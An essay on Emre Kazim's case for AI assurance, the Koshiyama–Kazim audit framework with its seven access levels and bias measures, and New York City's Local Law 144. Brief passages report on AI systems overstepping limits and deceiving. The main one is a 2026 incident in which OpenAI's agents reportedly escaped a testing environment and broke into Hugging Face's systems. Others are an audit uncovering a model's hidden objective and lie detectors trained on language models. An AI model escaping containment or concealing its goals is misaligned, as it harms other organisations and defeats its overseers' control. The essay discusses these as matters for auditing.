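# Emre Kazim on algorithm auditing and AI assurance

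## Kazim's career and his case for an AI assurance industry

Emre Kazim trained as a philosopher and co-founded Holistic AI, a London company that sells software for auditing and governing artificial intelligence. Since 2020 he has argued, nearly always with co-authors, that AI ethics should become a practice of audit and assurance, modelled on the auditing of company accounts. In this view, a bank or an employer that relies on an algorithm should be able to show outsiders that the algorithm works and treats people lawfully, and a profession should exist to check this.

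The terms "audit" and "assurance" come from accountancy. An algorithm audit assesses whether an algorithmic system is legal, ethical and safe, using stated criteria. AI assurance is the process of declaring, on evidence, that a system meets set standards, practices or regulations. For software that scores loan applicants, an auditor might compare how often it rejects women and men, check whether anyone can explain a given rejection, and try to extract applicants' personal data from it. Assurance would be the statement to a regulator or to customers, based on those tests, that the software meets a named standard. A third-party audit is one done by an auditor who is independent of the people who build, sell or use the software. The bank's own staff could run the same tests, but an applicant who had been refused a loan would have little reason to trust their results.

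*Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "auditing" more broadly than accountants do. It covers developing and documenting a system, assessing how it behaves, mitigating any faults found, and only then declaring that it conforms to a standard. A financial audit also includes an assessment and a declaration, but not repairing the client's books.

### From Kant to computer science

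Kazim was born in London and studied chemistry at University College London (UCL) before changing discipline. He said on a 2023 podcast by Red Clover Advisors, a privacy consultancy, that his doctorate was in ethics and dealt with Immanuel Kant. He then wrote an article on how digital technologies were disrupting the structures of the state. He recalled in AI Data & Analytics Network's *The Rise of Algorithmic Auditing* that the article led him to other people who worried about what they then called digital ethics. A friend in UCL's computer science department mentioned that the engineers wanted colleagues from other fields. Kazim became a research fellow there with no engineering background, and in 2018 he met Adriano Koshiyama, a doctoral student in the department, according to International Curators Forum's *Emre Kazim*.

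At the time, newspapers were full of stories about Cambridge Analytica, the firm in the scandal over Facebook data and voter manipulation, and about American courts that used algorithms to predict reoffending. Amazon had retired a tool for sifting CVs after it proved biased against women. In a 2022 interview with Eva Behrens, *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI*, Kazim said that he followed regulation and questions such as consent, while Koshiyama worked on how to test algorithms technically. People wanted someone to assess these systems, he said, but nobody had an evidence base for how to do it. Koshiyama led the writing of an audit framework, the two tried it in practice, and then they spun out a company.

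Holistic AI's profile, *Emre Kazim*, dates the company's founding to 2020. Kazim was chief operating officer in 2022 and is now co-chief executive with Koshiyama. The company says it has worked with organisations including Unilever, Michelin, the insurer Mapfre and Wikimedia, and that Kazim has published more than 50 peer-reviewed articles. He is a member of the OECD's network of AI experts.

### Why he gave up the word "ethics"

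Kazim's philosophical commitments are stronger than the language of auditing suggests. In *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, Hanna and Kazim (2021) treat AI ethics as one part of digital ethics, which also covers technologies such as big data analytics and blockchain. They criticize the field for lumping together legal compliance, futurist speculation and moral panic without shared principles. Their remedy is broadly Kantian. They hold that people have dignity, a worth beyond any price, so nobody may treat a person merely as a means or as a thing. Designers therefore must not build systems that discriminate, manipulate people against their real needs, or collect data everywhere without rational consent. Hanna and Kazim also distinguish morality from legality, arguing that an employer who watches remote workers through their computers wrongs them even if the surveillance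 is lawful. They want the law to follow morality here, whatever the cost to business.

*A High-Level Overview of AI Ethics* (Kazim and Koshiyama, 2021), an article in the journal *Patterns*, is a more introductory account of the same field. It covers the field's basic concepts, approaches and central themes.

In business, Kazim stopped using the word "ethical". He told Behrens that everyone has an ethical worldview and will argue for it, so a company that calls a system ethical enters a political contest. He preferred "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI, and best of all "auditing", which industry already understood. He also distrusted companies' new ethics boards because he saw no reason for a tiny group to settle ethical questions for everyone. Later, on the Red Clover Advisors podcast, he jokingly called such a group "the council of the virtuous". He would keep a board for cases that are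 legal but morally dubious, but he thought ordinary assessments of how an algorithm performs should follow a process that anyone can inspect and repeat.

This approach has a drawback, as the example of the remote workers shows. An auditor who checks the monitoring software against employment and privacy law may well pass it. The moral wrong that Hanna and Kazim see would never come up unless somebody had written it into the criteria. Koshiyama and colleagues concede the narrower point that a declaration of assurance does not necessarily mean a system complies with every relevant law, because it covers only what the framework behind the audit covers.

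### Principles, design, assurance

Kazim and his co-authors also describe the move from AI ethics to audit as a history in three phases. In the first, organisations published principles, such as fairness and transparency. In the second, engineers tried to build ethics into the design of their systems. The third, current phase aims to standardise the field and put it into practice. Kazim had used much the same scheme in a 2020 paper, *AI Assurance Processes*, where the second phase is called "processes" and the third is assurance, whose growth will probably depend on how far regulators intervene.

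Koshiyama and colleagues point out that the principles of accountability, fairness and transparency do not translate easily into engineering, where they affect the choice of algorithm, the infrastructure and the way a product reaches its users. A lender can sincerely endorse fairness without knowing how to test its models for it or which of them would fail.

Kazim argues less explicitly against stopping at ethical design, but his account of the UCL years gives a reason not to. He and Koshiyama wanted an assessment that was technically meaningful and that they could explain to citizens, customers and regulators. Engineers may carefully build their values into a product and still have no evidence to show these people beyond their own word.

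The scheme's last phase is the service that Holistic AI was founded to sell, which is a reason to scrutinize it. The scheme is also a little too neat, since the phases do not really replace one another. The framework sorts what an auditor should examine into four risk verticals (robustness, bias, explainability and privacy), which Koshiyama and colleagues align with principles from a European Commission white paper. An auditor in the third phase still applies the first phase's list, but someone now has to produce evidence for each item.

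### The argument for an industry

The case for an AI assurance industry starts with the scale of automated decision-making. Koshiyama, Treleaven and Kazim (2021), in *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, expected billions of algorithms, many of them making decisions in real time with hardly any human involvement, in fields from medicine to finance. They called this "Big Algo", after big data. Such systems can badly embarrass their owners. The framework paper's examples include Google's photo software, which labelled a Black couple as gorillas in 2015, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which spread racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter. The case rests partly on the expectation that companies will buy assurance to avoid financial and reputational damage before any law requires them to.

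Kazim and his co-authors think public concern has shifted since the 2010s from data protection (who holds personal information and on what terms) to "algorithm conduct" (how a system behaves once it has the data). In Infosys Knowledge Institute's *Understanding the Ethics of Algorithms, AI, and Automation with Emre Kazim* (2023), he described the last decade as dominated by data and this one by algorithms.

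A company can store its customers' records in full compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and then train a model on them that exposes some of those records to strangers. A hiring model can discriminate using information that the employer holds lawfully. Kazim told Behrens that data protection impact assessments, which review a project's privacy risks, had turned out to serve a limited purpose, because machine learning is much more complicated than the data that goes into it. Some people had at first assumed that AI would need only an equivalent of these assessments.

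He also argues from precedent. Cybersecurity began as a peripheral concern and became an industry once everyone depended on networked computers. Data protection developed similarly. On the Red Clover Advisors podcast, he said he was convinced that AI governance would be the next standard process alongside them. The parallel is suggestive, but both of his examples became thriving industries, and a fair test would also include worries about technology that never produced one.

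Koshiyama and colleagues predict that governments, business and society will come to require formal assurance that algorithms are legal, ethical and safe, as with financial audits. They say flatly that meeting some standard "will become mandatory", citing the growing number of calls for responsible development and proper governance. Such calls are weak evidence of future law, but by the time the paper reached a journal, New York City already required bias audits of hiring software under its Local Law 144, which gave the forecast some support.

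Compulsory audits would need somebody to issue the certificates. The framework paper describes certification as a final stamp, confirming that a system, process or organisation has satisfied a given set of standards, and it lists several things one might stamp:

- the system itself, together with the way its owner governs it, in something like an operating licence;
- a system in a particular sector, under that sector's own regulator or standards body;
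- a "responsible AI officer", by analogy with the data protection officers whom many companies now employ;
- the engineers, through a licence or membership of an accrediting body.

A certificate might also cover a single vertical, so a product could be certified for privacy but not for robustness. The paper leaves open whether a whole system should get one certificate or several, who the certifying authorities would be, and whether they would be separate from the auditors.

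Insurance comes last, as a market that Koshiyama and colleagues suggest could develop once assurance has matured. Companies that automate may need cover against what their algorithms do, and insurers would use audit reports to understand the risk on each vertical and price the policies. This seems plausible, but an audit would give an insurer only part of what it needs. Motor insurers price policies from long records of accidents and claims. An audit describes the condition of one system on one day, so it doesn't show how often such systems end up costing their owners money.

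### How far the comparison with accountants holds

Kazim thinks the comparison with financial auditing is limited. He told Behrens that a financial audit usually just describes the current situation, but his company does more. It establishes where a system operates and who is responsible for it, identifies the relevant risks (bias for hiring software, but not for a trading algorithm), tests for them and recommends remedies. Once the client has applied the remedies, the company declares that "this system is assured". He compared the process to a medical diagnosis.

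The medical comparison is apt, but it also shows the problem with an auditor advising on repairs and then certifying the result. Nobody objects when a doctor prescribes a treatment and later declares the patient well, whereas the auditor is assessing work he contributed to. Kazim said in 2023 that clients carry out the repairs themselves, which helps. But the firm is still judging whether its own advice worked, for a customer who wants to hear that it did.

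A less discussed difference is that financial accounts are measured in money, while the four risk verticals have no common unit. Improving one can also worsen another. Koshiyama and colleagues note that reducing a measure of bias may lower accuracy, and that better privacy can make it harder to find out whether a system harms a particular group. They write that the right balance depends on the use, the jurisdiction, and the risk appetite and values of the organisation that deploys the system. Kazim hoped to avoid disputes over values by dropping the word "ethics", but they return when someone has to set the thresholds, and the client has a say in setting them.

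Alex Engler made the most developed case against relying on audits in a paper for the Brookings Institution, *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. He argues that people associate auditing with accountability although "auditing does not automatically produce accountability", but he does not oppose audits. He illustrates the point by comparing two audits of hiring software. HireVue, which sells candidate assessments, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. The auditors read the documentation for one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. Its competitor Pymetrics opened its source code, data and documentation to researchers at Northeastern University, who examined seven models without telling the company beforehand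 what they would look for. The researchers received their funding as a grant before the results were in and kept the right to publish.

Engler points out that academics with other means of support did a better job than a firm that depended on its clients' fees. Two audits cannot prove that this dependence caused the difference, but the mechanism he describes is common in business. Auditors have to sell audits, and companies that would rather not hear bad news can shop around for another auditor.

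He then asks what keeps financial auditors honest, and finds little of it in AI.

| What disciplines the auditor | In company accounts | In AI, as Engler describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Market pressure | An auditor who misses a fraud loses trust, as Ernst & Young did over the German firm Wirecard | Harms fall on scattered individuals and are hard to spot; biased software does not bankrupt its owner |
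| Professional standards | Accepted auditing standards narrow the auditor's choices | No equivalent, hence the gulf between the HireVue and Pymetrics audits |
| Liability | Auditors who knowingly or negligently enable fraud are liable | None, unless a contract provides for it |
| Public oversight | A dedicated oversight board, and tax inspectors who check returns | No clear parallel |

The safeguards in financial auditing work less well than they appear to. Engler reports that the oversight board has made little use of its powers, and Wirecard's alleged fraud came to about $2 billion even though its auditor was licensed, regulated and had a famous name to protect. If auditing can fail that badly with all these safeguards, an AI auditor with none of them offers much less assurance.

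Engler and Kazim both think a well-made algorithm can treat people more fairly than human judges and recruiters do, and that careful checking therefore makes more sense than a general ban. Kazim told the AI Data & Analytics Network that AI should be regulated. He has also said that a competitive market in independent audits would probably need a generally accepted best practice first, so that firms compete on how well they deliver an assessment and not on what counts as one. This partly meets Engler's demand for standards but does not address liability or who pays.

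Engler and Kazim disagree about what should count as an audit. Engler wants auditors to have unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models, and suggests that under proper standards the HireVue exercise might count only as a case study or review. The framework that Kazim co-wrote has seven levels of access, and at the lowest an auditor sees only documents about the process. HireVue's exercise would easily fit there. Kazim's framework is more practical, since many companies will not show their code to anyone, but it lets a firm that has disclosed very little announce that it has passed an audit. How serious this problem is would depend largely on whether the firm had to state the level of access in its announcement.

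The missing institutions have developed slowly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) still listed agreed standards for assessing risk, skilled professionals and strong regulators among the requirements for an effective system. *Mind the Gap*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, describes accreditation criteria for outside auditors as still evolving, and assurance for large language models as in its infancy. ISO/IEC 22989, one of the international standards that Koshiyama and colleagues cite as a sign of progress, is largely a set of shared definitions. These are a real step, since accountants had to agree on what a liability was before they could audit one, but they do not establish when a system should fail an audit.

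Kazim also has an interest in compulsory audits, because Holistic AI stands to gain if governments require them. The paper that predicts this requirement also predicts "exponential growth" for algorithm auditing over the coming decade. Its twenty-two authors' affiliations include Holistic AI and Unilever, one of the company's clients. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but the evidence for it should come from people with less at stake.

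### From auditor to governance platform

The company has meanwhile shifted its focus from auditing towards AI governance software. In 2022 Behrens introduced it as an algorithm auditing company. A year later Kazim told podcast listeners that most businesses first need an inventory, because departments buy, build and try out algorithms without senior management knowing which ones are in use. The company's current profile of him doesn't mention auditing and instead describes an AI governance platform that helps enterprises adopt AI with confidence. Technology Record's *Holistic AI*, a promotional listing, describes software that discovers a client's AI projects, assesses their risks, suggests remedies and reports to executives on a dashboard.

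The newest concern is agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails or making payments without a person approving each step. In Holistic AI's *Vahé Torossian on Enterprise AI Governance*, Kazim interviews Torossian, a former Microsoft executive and new member of his board. Torossian argues that agents work too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise, so other software will have to do it. Kazim sets up this argument by remarking that most executives still treat governance as an afterthought.

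A governance platform is for a company's own managers, whereas the third-party audit described in the papers is for people outside the company, such as rejected applicants, regulators and perhaps insurers. Selling a platform eases the conflict of interest, because the vendor need not present itself as an impartial judge of its customers. The platform may also make later audits cheaper, since an auditor can hardly examine systems that nobody has listed. But it does not oblige the customer to show the results to anyone.

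Kazim's emphasis has shifted again in his recent public conversations. In October 2025, three years after calling ethics "too contentious" a word for the work, he appeared on a podcast of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. According to the firm's summary, he and the host, Raj Mahapatra, discussed the worry that a compliance mindset is crowding out ethics and the need for ethical conversations that go beyond what regulators require.

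## How the audit framework works

Koshiyama and colleagues posted the first version of *Towards algorithm auditing* in 2021, under a title that called it a survey, and published the peer-reviewed version in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2024. They work at universities, companies and public bodies, including the UK's tax authority. Much of the article surveys techniques that computer scientists had already developed, mostly in separate lines of research. It adds a scheme that auditors can use to look up which tests apply, given the stage the system has reached, the risk in question and how much of the system the developer will show.

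### Activities, stages and verticals

The four activities of an audit (development, assessment, mitigation and assurance) form a loop, because mitigation often means changing the model, which then has to be retrained and reassessed before anyone can give assurance. Koshiyama and colleagues outline how this would work with full access. The auditors interview the business and development teams about the system's purpose, examine it with its developers and write a report with recommendations. The developers then rebuild the system and the auditors test it again. With minimal access, the developers assess themselves, receive recommendations and end up with a document that lists points for later checks.

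Development has five stages: setting up the data and the task, preparing the input variables, selecting a model, processing and reporting its results, and deploying it. The framework combines these stages with the four risk verticals in a grid of twenty cells, each with a suggested check. A lender concerned about bias would first check whether the data contain a balanced population. Later the lender can constrain the model during training so that it treats groups alike, measure bias in the results, and keep measuring it after launch. Checking every stage helps because a test of the finished model may show that it rejects too many women without revealing that few women appeared in the training data.

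The robustness vertical covers both how well a system performs and how well it withstands attack. Two of the authors' formulas separate these. Here f(x) is the model's output for an input x, y is the correct answer, and L is the penalty for a wrong one:

expected loss = average of L(y, f(x))

adversarial risk = average of the largest L(y, f(x + δ)) that any permitted change δ can cause

Expected loss is a model's average error. Adversarial risk is its average error when an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each input. A fraud detector could have a low expected loss and still be easy to fool, if criminals can get a payment past it by changing the amount by a few pence.

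The kind of explainability needed depends on who wants the explanation. Designers mostly want a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour across a population, while a rejected applicant or a judge needs a local explanation of one decision. Auditors test for privacy leaks from the model as well as from the stored data. An attacker may be able to copy a model by querying it often enough, or work out from its answers whether a particular person's records were in the training data. To test for bias, the auditor has to choose among several definitions of fairness, some of which require information the developer may not have provided.

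### The seven levels of access

Computer scientists usually call a system a "black box" if an outsider can see only its inputs and outputs, and a "white box" if everything is open to inspection. Koshiyama and colleagues reject this two-way division because real audits fall along a continuum. For example, one auditor might only be able to send invented applications to a lender's model, while another has the real applications and a record of who repaid. Some researchers would call both audits black-box because neither auditor knows how the model works inside, but only the one with the repayment records can measure how often the model is wrong. Koshiyama and colleagues also want a business to be able to choose a degree of disclosure that it finds comfortable or that the law requires.

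At Level 1, process access, the auditor cannot run the model and relies on checklists and the developers' reports about their work. At Level 2, model access, the lender lets the auditor query the model, and perhaps discloses the names and ranges of its variables, but shares no real data. The auditor can invent applications and change one detail at a time to see which variables matter and how easily a small change produces a wrong decision. The auditor can also attempt some privacy attacks.

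Level 3, input access, adds x, the real applications on which the lender trained and validated the model. The auditor can compare how often the model approves different groups of real people, or build a simpler model that imitates it and is easier to explain. Level 4, outcome access, adds y, the record of what actually happened. The auditor can then measure accuracy, compare error rates between groups, build a competing model as a benchmark and check for "concept drift", a change over time in how the inputs relate to the outcomes. By this level, the lender has shared a good deal of data but little or no intellectual property.

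At Level 5, parameter control, the auditor can also adjust θ, the numbers that the model learned in training, without being told the type of model. Adjusting them shows how stable the predictions, explanations and bias measures are. Level 6 adds the learning goal, the quantity that the developers trained the model to optimise. The auditor can then refit the model and see how much performance the lender would lose by reducing bias. At Level 7, the "white box", the auditor knows as much as the developer, including the architecture, and can question the choice of model. The developer will probably want agreements on confidentiality and intellectual property first.

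The authors match each level to a typical application and a suitable form of oversight.

| Level | Information concealed | Detail of feedback | Typical application | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Process | Very high | Low | Sales forecasting | Guidelines |
| 2 Model | High | Medium | Cyber security | External audit or certification |
| 3 Input | High | Medium | Recruitment | External audit |
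| 4 Outcome | High to medium | High to medium | Credit scoring | External audit |
| 5 Parameters | Medium | High | Facial recognition | External audit |
| 6 Learning goal | Medium | High | Algorithmic trading | Internal or external audit |
| 7 White box | Low | Very high | Self-driving vehicle | Internal audit |

Levels 5 and 6 are the least convincing because an auditor who can adjust all of a model's parameters can often guess what kind of model it is, unless the developer builds a special interface to hide this. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters much more in practice, as the paper's two measures of bias show.

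### Two measures of bias

Both measures compare groups. Statistical parity difference (SPD) expresses what the authors call equality of outcome, and it is one group's selection rate minus the other's. AIF360, the open-source toolkit that they cite for both measures, defines it in the same way. Writing ŷ = 1 for a favourable prediction:

SPD = P(ŷ = 1 given group A) − P(ŷ = 1 given group B)

Average odds difference (AOD) expresses equality of opportunity. It uses the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of qualified people whom the model selects, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unqualified people whom it selects:

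AOD = ½ × [(FPR of A − FPR of B) + (TPR of A − TPR of B)]

On either measure, zero means no difference, but a model can score zero on one and not the other. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified for a job, and a hiring model selects 80% of the qualified candidates and 10% of the unqualified candidates in each group.

| Share of the group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 48% | 32% |
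| Unqualified and selected | 4% | 6% |
| Selected in total | 52% | 38% |

The parity difference is 0.14. The impact ratio, which is the lower selection rate divided by the higher, is 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule used in the United States, a ratio below 0.80 suggests adverse impact. Two auditors with different levels of access would reach different results here, even if both calculated correctly. A Level 3 auditor, who sees only inputs and predictions, would report a disparity. A Level 4 auditor, who also has the true outcomes, would find identical error rates and an average odds difference of zero.

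The disparity comes entirely from the difference in qualifications. When the error rates are equal, the parity difference is (TPR − FPR) multiplied by the difference between the groups' shares of qualified people, here 0.7 × 0.2. If those shares differ, a model with equal error rates can reach parity only by selecting unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless. Koshiyama and colleagues mention the general result that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once.

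This model may not even fail their own idea of equality of outcome. They write that groups should receive equal scores if they have equal ability, and the groups in the example do not. But the formula has no term for ability, so an auditor who applies it mechanically will count any difference in qualifications as bias.

The Level 4 auditor shouldn't be too confident either, because somebody had to decide who was "qualified". If that was a manager who underrated group B, the equal error rates show only that the model matches the manager's judgments equally well for both groups. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that statistical parity is common where there are no objective labels. An auditor may have reason to prefer it even where labels exist. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts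 reoffending. They had the outcomes but chose statistical parity, because the outcomes depended on arrests and policing has a history of racial bias.

Another weakness of average odds difference is that its two halves can cancel out. If a model selects 60% of qualified people and 30% of unqualified people in group A, but 80% and 10% in group B, the measure is zero even though the model is much less accurate for group A. An auditor should report the two rates separately.

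Both measures require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to, but none of the seven levels explicitly includes this information. Without it, an auditor could know everything about a model and still be unable to tell how it treats women. In the authors' mortgage example, the model did not receive applicants' sex as an input, so the analysts needed to get it from elsewhere.

The levels also don't account for how much data the auditor gets. In the reoffending simulation, where the true parity difference was −0.07, more than a tenth of samples of 1,000 people indicated bias against the wrong group, as did a quarter of samples of 500. Aggregate figures can be more useful than the scale suggests. Zaccour and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into an algorithm that flagged suspected fraud in childcare allowances. The investigators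 received only tables of right and wrong predictions for each group and could not query the model. That would put them at Level 1, yet they could compute both bias measures, and their analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

### Trade-offs between the verticals

Koshiyama and colleagues think there is hardly ever a solution in trustworthy AI, "only trade-offs to be managed". To illustrate, they plot many versions of an algorithm by statistical parity and accuracy, and accept only the three with bias between −0.1 and 0.1 and accuracy of at least 0.53. The designer is supposed to set these limits by consulting the business, its users, standards and best practice. The numbers are only an example. An accuracy of 0.53 would be barely better than tossing a coin if the two outcomes were equally common.

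The hiring model above, with its parity difference of 0.14, would fall outside these limits. The employer could lower the difference to 0.10 and keep error rates equal by selecting only 60% of qualified candidates in each group. If the groups are the same size, accuracy would drop from 85% to 75% because the employer would reject more qualified people in both groups. The employer could instead apply a different standard to each group, which may be unlawful. A plot like this shows an employer the options, but it doesn't establish whether the original disparity was unfair.

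In other pairs of verticals, improving one sometimes improves the other. In one of the authors' charts, dropping every variable whose importance falls below 0.025 cuts the number of inputs from 20 to 8, which makes the model easier to explain and uses less personal data. In the mortgage example, an explanation technique showed that applicants' income weighed more heavily in decisions about women than about men. The authors also doubt the familiar claim that simple models are easier to explain but less accurate. They point out that a linear model may be the most accurate one, yet be hard to explain because its inputs have been so heavily processed.

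### The version that Holistic AI sells

Holistic AI's audit service follows the framework closely. In a case study that the UK government published in September 2023, the company lists four steps: triage, assessment, mitigation and assurance. Triage replaces the framework's development step. In it, the auditors document the system with the customer and assign a risk level based on the system's context, type of AI, inputs and outputs. The assessment covers up to five verticals because the company has added efficacy, the risk that a system performs worse than its use requires. The 2024 article treats accuracy as part of robustness. In their summary of the article for the OECD, Koshiyama and colleagues also use five verticals, and they recommend repeating audits periodically, particularly after a system changes.

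Customers have more say in the commercial version than the academic one might suggest. They decide which verticals to include and how deep the analysis should go. The company can also give conditional assurance while some repairs are outstanding. This flexibility is sensible for a firm that wants to find its own problems, but a job applicant who hears that an employer's software has passed an audit may not realise that the employer left out bias. The company acknowledges that limited access could make an audit shallower and says that its auditors extract as much information as possible. It does not mention the seven levels, although they would have been an easy way to tell readers what the auditors saw.

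### An untested scale

Kazim has said that he and Koshiyama tried the framework in practice, but the article reports no trial of it. Koshiyama and colleagues call their work "a first step" and describe it as a list of definitions and a taxonomy. They assert that audits become more accurate and richer with each level of access. Researchers could test this by planting faults in a system, giving teams of auditors different levels of access and counting the faults each team finds.

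Researchers have since done something similar. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an auditing game in which a team with a language model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. In their own experiments, they trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, their access to a model's internals and the number of queries they could make.

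The value of deeper access depended heavily on the task. For estimating a fairness gap in simple classifiers, it reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which anyone who can query the model can collect. Deeper access helped more with detecting a dishonest developer, who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the model's raw score and internal layers raised this to roughly 0.7 on average.

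At Levels 2 to 4, the auditor queries the model through whatever interface the developer provides and has to trust that the answers come from the model. Greater access is therefore most valuable when the auditor has reason to distrust the company. But Koshiyama and colleagues reserve white-box access for internal auditors and in-house consultants, and their example is the self-driving vehicle, which can kill people. Limiting that access to insiders is hard to reconcile with Kazim's case for outside scrutiny.

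Their reason is that full access would require the company to share data and trade secrets. In practice, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often see real-world behaviour that controlled tests miss. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies in other industries routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and to the penetration testers they pay to attack their systems. They propose that independent auditors of the most capable AI get deep access too, with some members of the team reading the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality.

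Brundage and colleagues define their own four levels, which measure how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, which they consider the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, though the top two levels are not yet feasible. A customer or regulator would probably find these levels more useful than a list of what the auditor could access, because auditors with the same access can differ greatly in how carefully they work.

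Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least the ability to query the system, because evidence from queries can be attributed to the system itself. This raises the question of whether Level 1, the lowest on the framework's scale, should count as an audit. For Cen and Alur, any further access should depend on the audit's purpose, meaning the claim being tested and the evidence that could refute it. Koshiyama and colleagues base the level more on the type of application and its risk, and sometimes ask for more access than their own tests require. For instance, they put New York City's bias audits at Level 4, although they say an auditor can compare selection rates at Level 3.

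### General-purpose models and agents

The framework fits systems that take an application and return a score or a yes or no. Its notation requires an input x, an output f(x) and a correct answer y. A letter drafted by a chatbot has no single correct version to compare it with, so Levels 3 and 4 are harder to tell apart. Error rates still make sense for a narrow use, such as sorting CVs, but the auditor has then assessed only that use, not the model in general.

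*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the most capable general-purpose models into three separate scales: access to the model, information about it, and time. It lists several kinds of access that don't fit into the seven levels. Evaluators might query a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, read its reasoning before it answers, or switch off the filters on its inputs and outputs. The paper classes all of these as black-box access, yet they can reveal dangerous abilities that an auditor restricted to the public product may miss by mistaking a refusal for an inability.

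Time is an equally serious omission. Charnock and colleagues note that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that fail.

Deeper access may not help if the auditor is looking for the wrong thing. Goyal and colleagues also trained lie detectors on four language models. With the most data and full access to the internal layers, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, deeper access made them slightly worse, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the original lies. This counts against the assumption that each level gives a more accurate audit than the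 one below it.

To audit an AI agent, an auditor needs records of what it did. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) therefore redefines grey-box access for agents as having the logs, the instructions in effect at the time and the record of which tools the agent used, but not the model's weights or training data. A company that runs an agent on another firm's model typically has this access. If the agent sends a customer's file to the wrong person, these records may show how it happened, which the weights alone would not. White-box access, as Koshiyama and colleagues define it, covers everything about the model but does not specify any of these records.

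An incident in 2026 shows how poorly a single number would describe such an inquiry. OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so the framework would place them at Level 1, the same level as someone checking a sales forecast against a list. Level 1 would not reflect the time limit, the agreed questions or the company's power to redact, all of which affect how far readers can rely on the findings.

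## Auditing hiring software under New York City's Local Law 144

The framework suits hiring software better than it suits chatbots and agents. In *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues (2021) applied it to tools that sort CVs, analyse video interviews or estimate personality from games. They noted that New York City's politicians were already debating whether to require audits of such tools. Two months after the paper came out, the city council passed Local Law 144, the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

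### The 2021 proposal

Kazim and colleagues list four risks: breaking the law, damage to reputation, financial loss and loss of control over the system. All four are risks to the company that builds or buys the tool, which makes sense in a paper meant to persuade companies to commission audits. Rejected applicants matter in this list mainly because they might sue or talk to a newspaper. Kazim and colleagues address applicants' own interests later, under the bias vertical, where they call fairness an ethical imperative as well as a legal one.

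The audit would cover the data, the model and how the developers built it. Deleting applicants' sex from their CVs is not enough, because other details can reveal it. Amazon's abandoned tool, for example, marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Auditors would look for such proxies in the inputs, check whether the model works for people unlike those in its training data, and ask the developers why they used each feature. The authors also think it good practice to give rejected candidates a reason, but consider this less important for a graduate job with thousands of applicants than for a post in the civil service.

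How closely to inspect a tool depends partly on its place in the hiring process. Kazim and colleagues think that a simple filter at an early stage is probably low-risk, whereas a tool that decides who gets a final interview needs more scrutiny. This is questionable because an early filter may reject most of the applicants, and if nobody reads the applications it rejects, a mistake there will affect more people and is less likely to be noticed.

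The paper recommends high-level access for hiring tools because they are high-risk. The table in the general framework lists recruitment lower, at Level 3. With that access, an auditor could not calculate the error-rate measures in the 2021 paper or properly examine the choice of model.

### What the law requires

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool on candidates for jobs or promotion in New York City. This is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Kazim returned to the subject in *Bias audit laws* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote and which sets out the final rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The rules took effect on 5 July 2023, after two postponements.

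An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The rules evidently do not count the audit fee as such an interest, so the worry about auditors who depend on their clients remains. The rules also do not require auditors to have any qualification.

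The employer, or often the vendor on behalf of its customers, gives the auditor the tool's outputs and the candidates' sex and race or ethnicity. The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each group. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations of the two. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, including the impact ratios and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. At least ten working days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates what the tool assesses, what data it collects and how to request an alternative. Local Law 144 does not oblige the employer to grant the request, and it sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though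 it would risk a lawsuit under federal discrimination law.

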